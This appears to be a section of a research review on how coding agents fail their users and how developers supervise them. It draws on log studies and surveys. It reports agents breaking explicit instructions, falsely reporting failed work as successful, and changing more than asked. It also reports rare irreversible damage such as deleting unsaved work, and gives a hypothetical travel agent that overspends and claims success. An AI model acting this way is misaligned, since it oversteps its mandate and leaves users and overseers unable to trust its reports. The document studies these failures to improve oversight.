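### What goes wrong and who notices

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers objected to. The study combined the April version of SWE-chat with sessions from another logging tool, SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions. Because it includes SWE-chat data, it does not independently confirm SWE-chat's findings.

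The researchers defined misalignment as a breakdown between developer and agent that became visible when the developer objected or corrected the agent. A language model found 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. An episode could take more than one form.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | Marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required |
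| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Added endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Announced a successful upload that had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke a feature that had worked before |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% | Blamed stored data for a fault in one file |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% | Treated a question as permission to change code |
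| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% | Used the wrong file path |

Most episodes (90.5%) wasted effort and reduced trust but did no damage to the software or its surroundings. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work the developer had not saved to the project's history. These proportions are rough, because the model's severity labels matched the researchers' labels in only 64% of test cases.

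The logs showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The 3% figure can't be used to judge how often agents catch their own mistakes, because errors that an agent repaired before the developer complained would usually not enter the data. The data also omit errors that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed by hand without objecting.

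The same problem affects the comparison between code editors, where people tend to work closely with the agent, and terminals, where they tend to delegate larger tasks. The researchers found 0.132 episodes per user message in editors and 0.051 in terminals. Agents in terminals may have made fewer mistakes, or their users may have noticed fewer. Damage caused by terminal agents more often reached beyond the code, for example to a live website.

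Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of misalignment fell, but a growing share of the remaining cases involved agents breaking instructions or falsely reporting what they had done. A developer who checks only whether the code runs could miss both problems. Similarly, the Lisbon agent might make a valid booking that exceeds the €900 limit, then report that it had met every requirement.

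### What developers say they do

Logs do not record whether people watch an agent work, but researchers can ask about it in surveys. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

By contrast, the 17 experienced developers interviewed a year earlier for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched agents in real time. They set limits beforehand, gave the agent small tasks and reviewed the finished code. One had found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, and agents have changed considerably since, so the studies do not necessarily conflict. But some of those interviewed neither approved each action nor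 watched the run. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners moved between setting limits, watching and reviewing afterwards, depending on factors such as trust, risk and time pressure.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, the most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Permission prompts mainly guard against such commands, so even perfect prompts would not address the most common reasons for intervening.

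About 65% of developers also wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. A model that times check-ins using only error rates and time doesn't account for either preference. Developers who had intervened because an agent was using too much time or money were more likely to want a check-in when it used more than expected (63%, compared with 20% of the others).

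No single default level of autonomy is likely to suit everyone. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. The rest came from other factors, including how each person treated particular activities.

Anthropic interprets its logs as evidence that people who stop approving actions still do some active monitoring. In their survey, Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review and did not use more safeguards to compensate. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The researchers did not test whether these developers interrupted agents more often, so they may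 still have been watching the run.

Although 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often cannot keep up with the demands of real-time oversight, partly because people find it hard to switch from quick judgements to careful analysis mid-task.

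### Where the accounts agree and differ

The 57% of developers who say they watch and intervene could be right even though logs record interruptions in fewer than one turn in ten, because people who are watching often have no reason to step in. But there is good reason to doubt people's reports of their own attention. About half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read permission requests carefully, yet most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. The gap is large, though the groups and settings were different.

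Surveys and logs agree more on why people step in than on how often agents do too much. Misunderstandings and missing context appear near the top of the survey answers, Anthropic's list of interruptions and the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied. Half of the surveyed developers said they intervene because agents do too much, but this problem appeared in only 10% of the logged episodes. The survey asked whether something was a reason at all, so a problem that each developer meets occasionally can still produce a high percentage.

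The clearest mismatch is that agents ask fewer questions than developers want. More than half of developers want a check-in when instructions are ambiguous, but SWE-chat recorded questions in only about 3% of turns. Better questions would solve only part of the problem, because Tang and colleagues traced about 15% of episodes to unclear instructions and 36% to agents failing to follow clear ones. If the traveller has already said "two nights" and the agent books three, asking how many nights they want would not have helped, but checking the booking against the original request might have caught the error.

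### People who do not write software

Almost all of this evidence concerns programmers. Anthropic's February study also covered the company's API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions on the API, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

Of those actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These are upper limits, because the model that labelled the data sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but this average is a poor guide to tasks like the Lisbon trip, where two of the eight steps are hard to undo.

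Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, provides the closest available data on everyday use in other professions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A plan view suits this division better than an approval prompt for every command.

The study inferred users' occupations from their sessions and counted a success as verified if there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. Expertise in the particular task made a bigger difference. Novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. When a session ran into trouble,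 novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for others.

Some of that gap may come from the method, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. The lawyers and managers in the data had also chosen to use a coding tool, so they may not resemble colleagues who use an agent for email or travel.

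Programmers have an unusual advantage in supervising agents because they can run tests, compare versions and review the work before releasing it. Anthropic cautions that people in fields without such checks may be slower to stop approving each action. A traveller has no test that proves a trip is right, and may be unable to get the money back if they review the booking only after paying. Someone who books two conferences a year will also never reach the hundreds of sessions over which experienced Claude Code users developed their habits.
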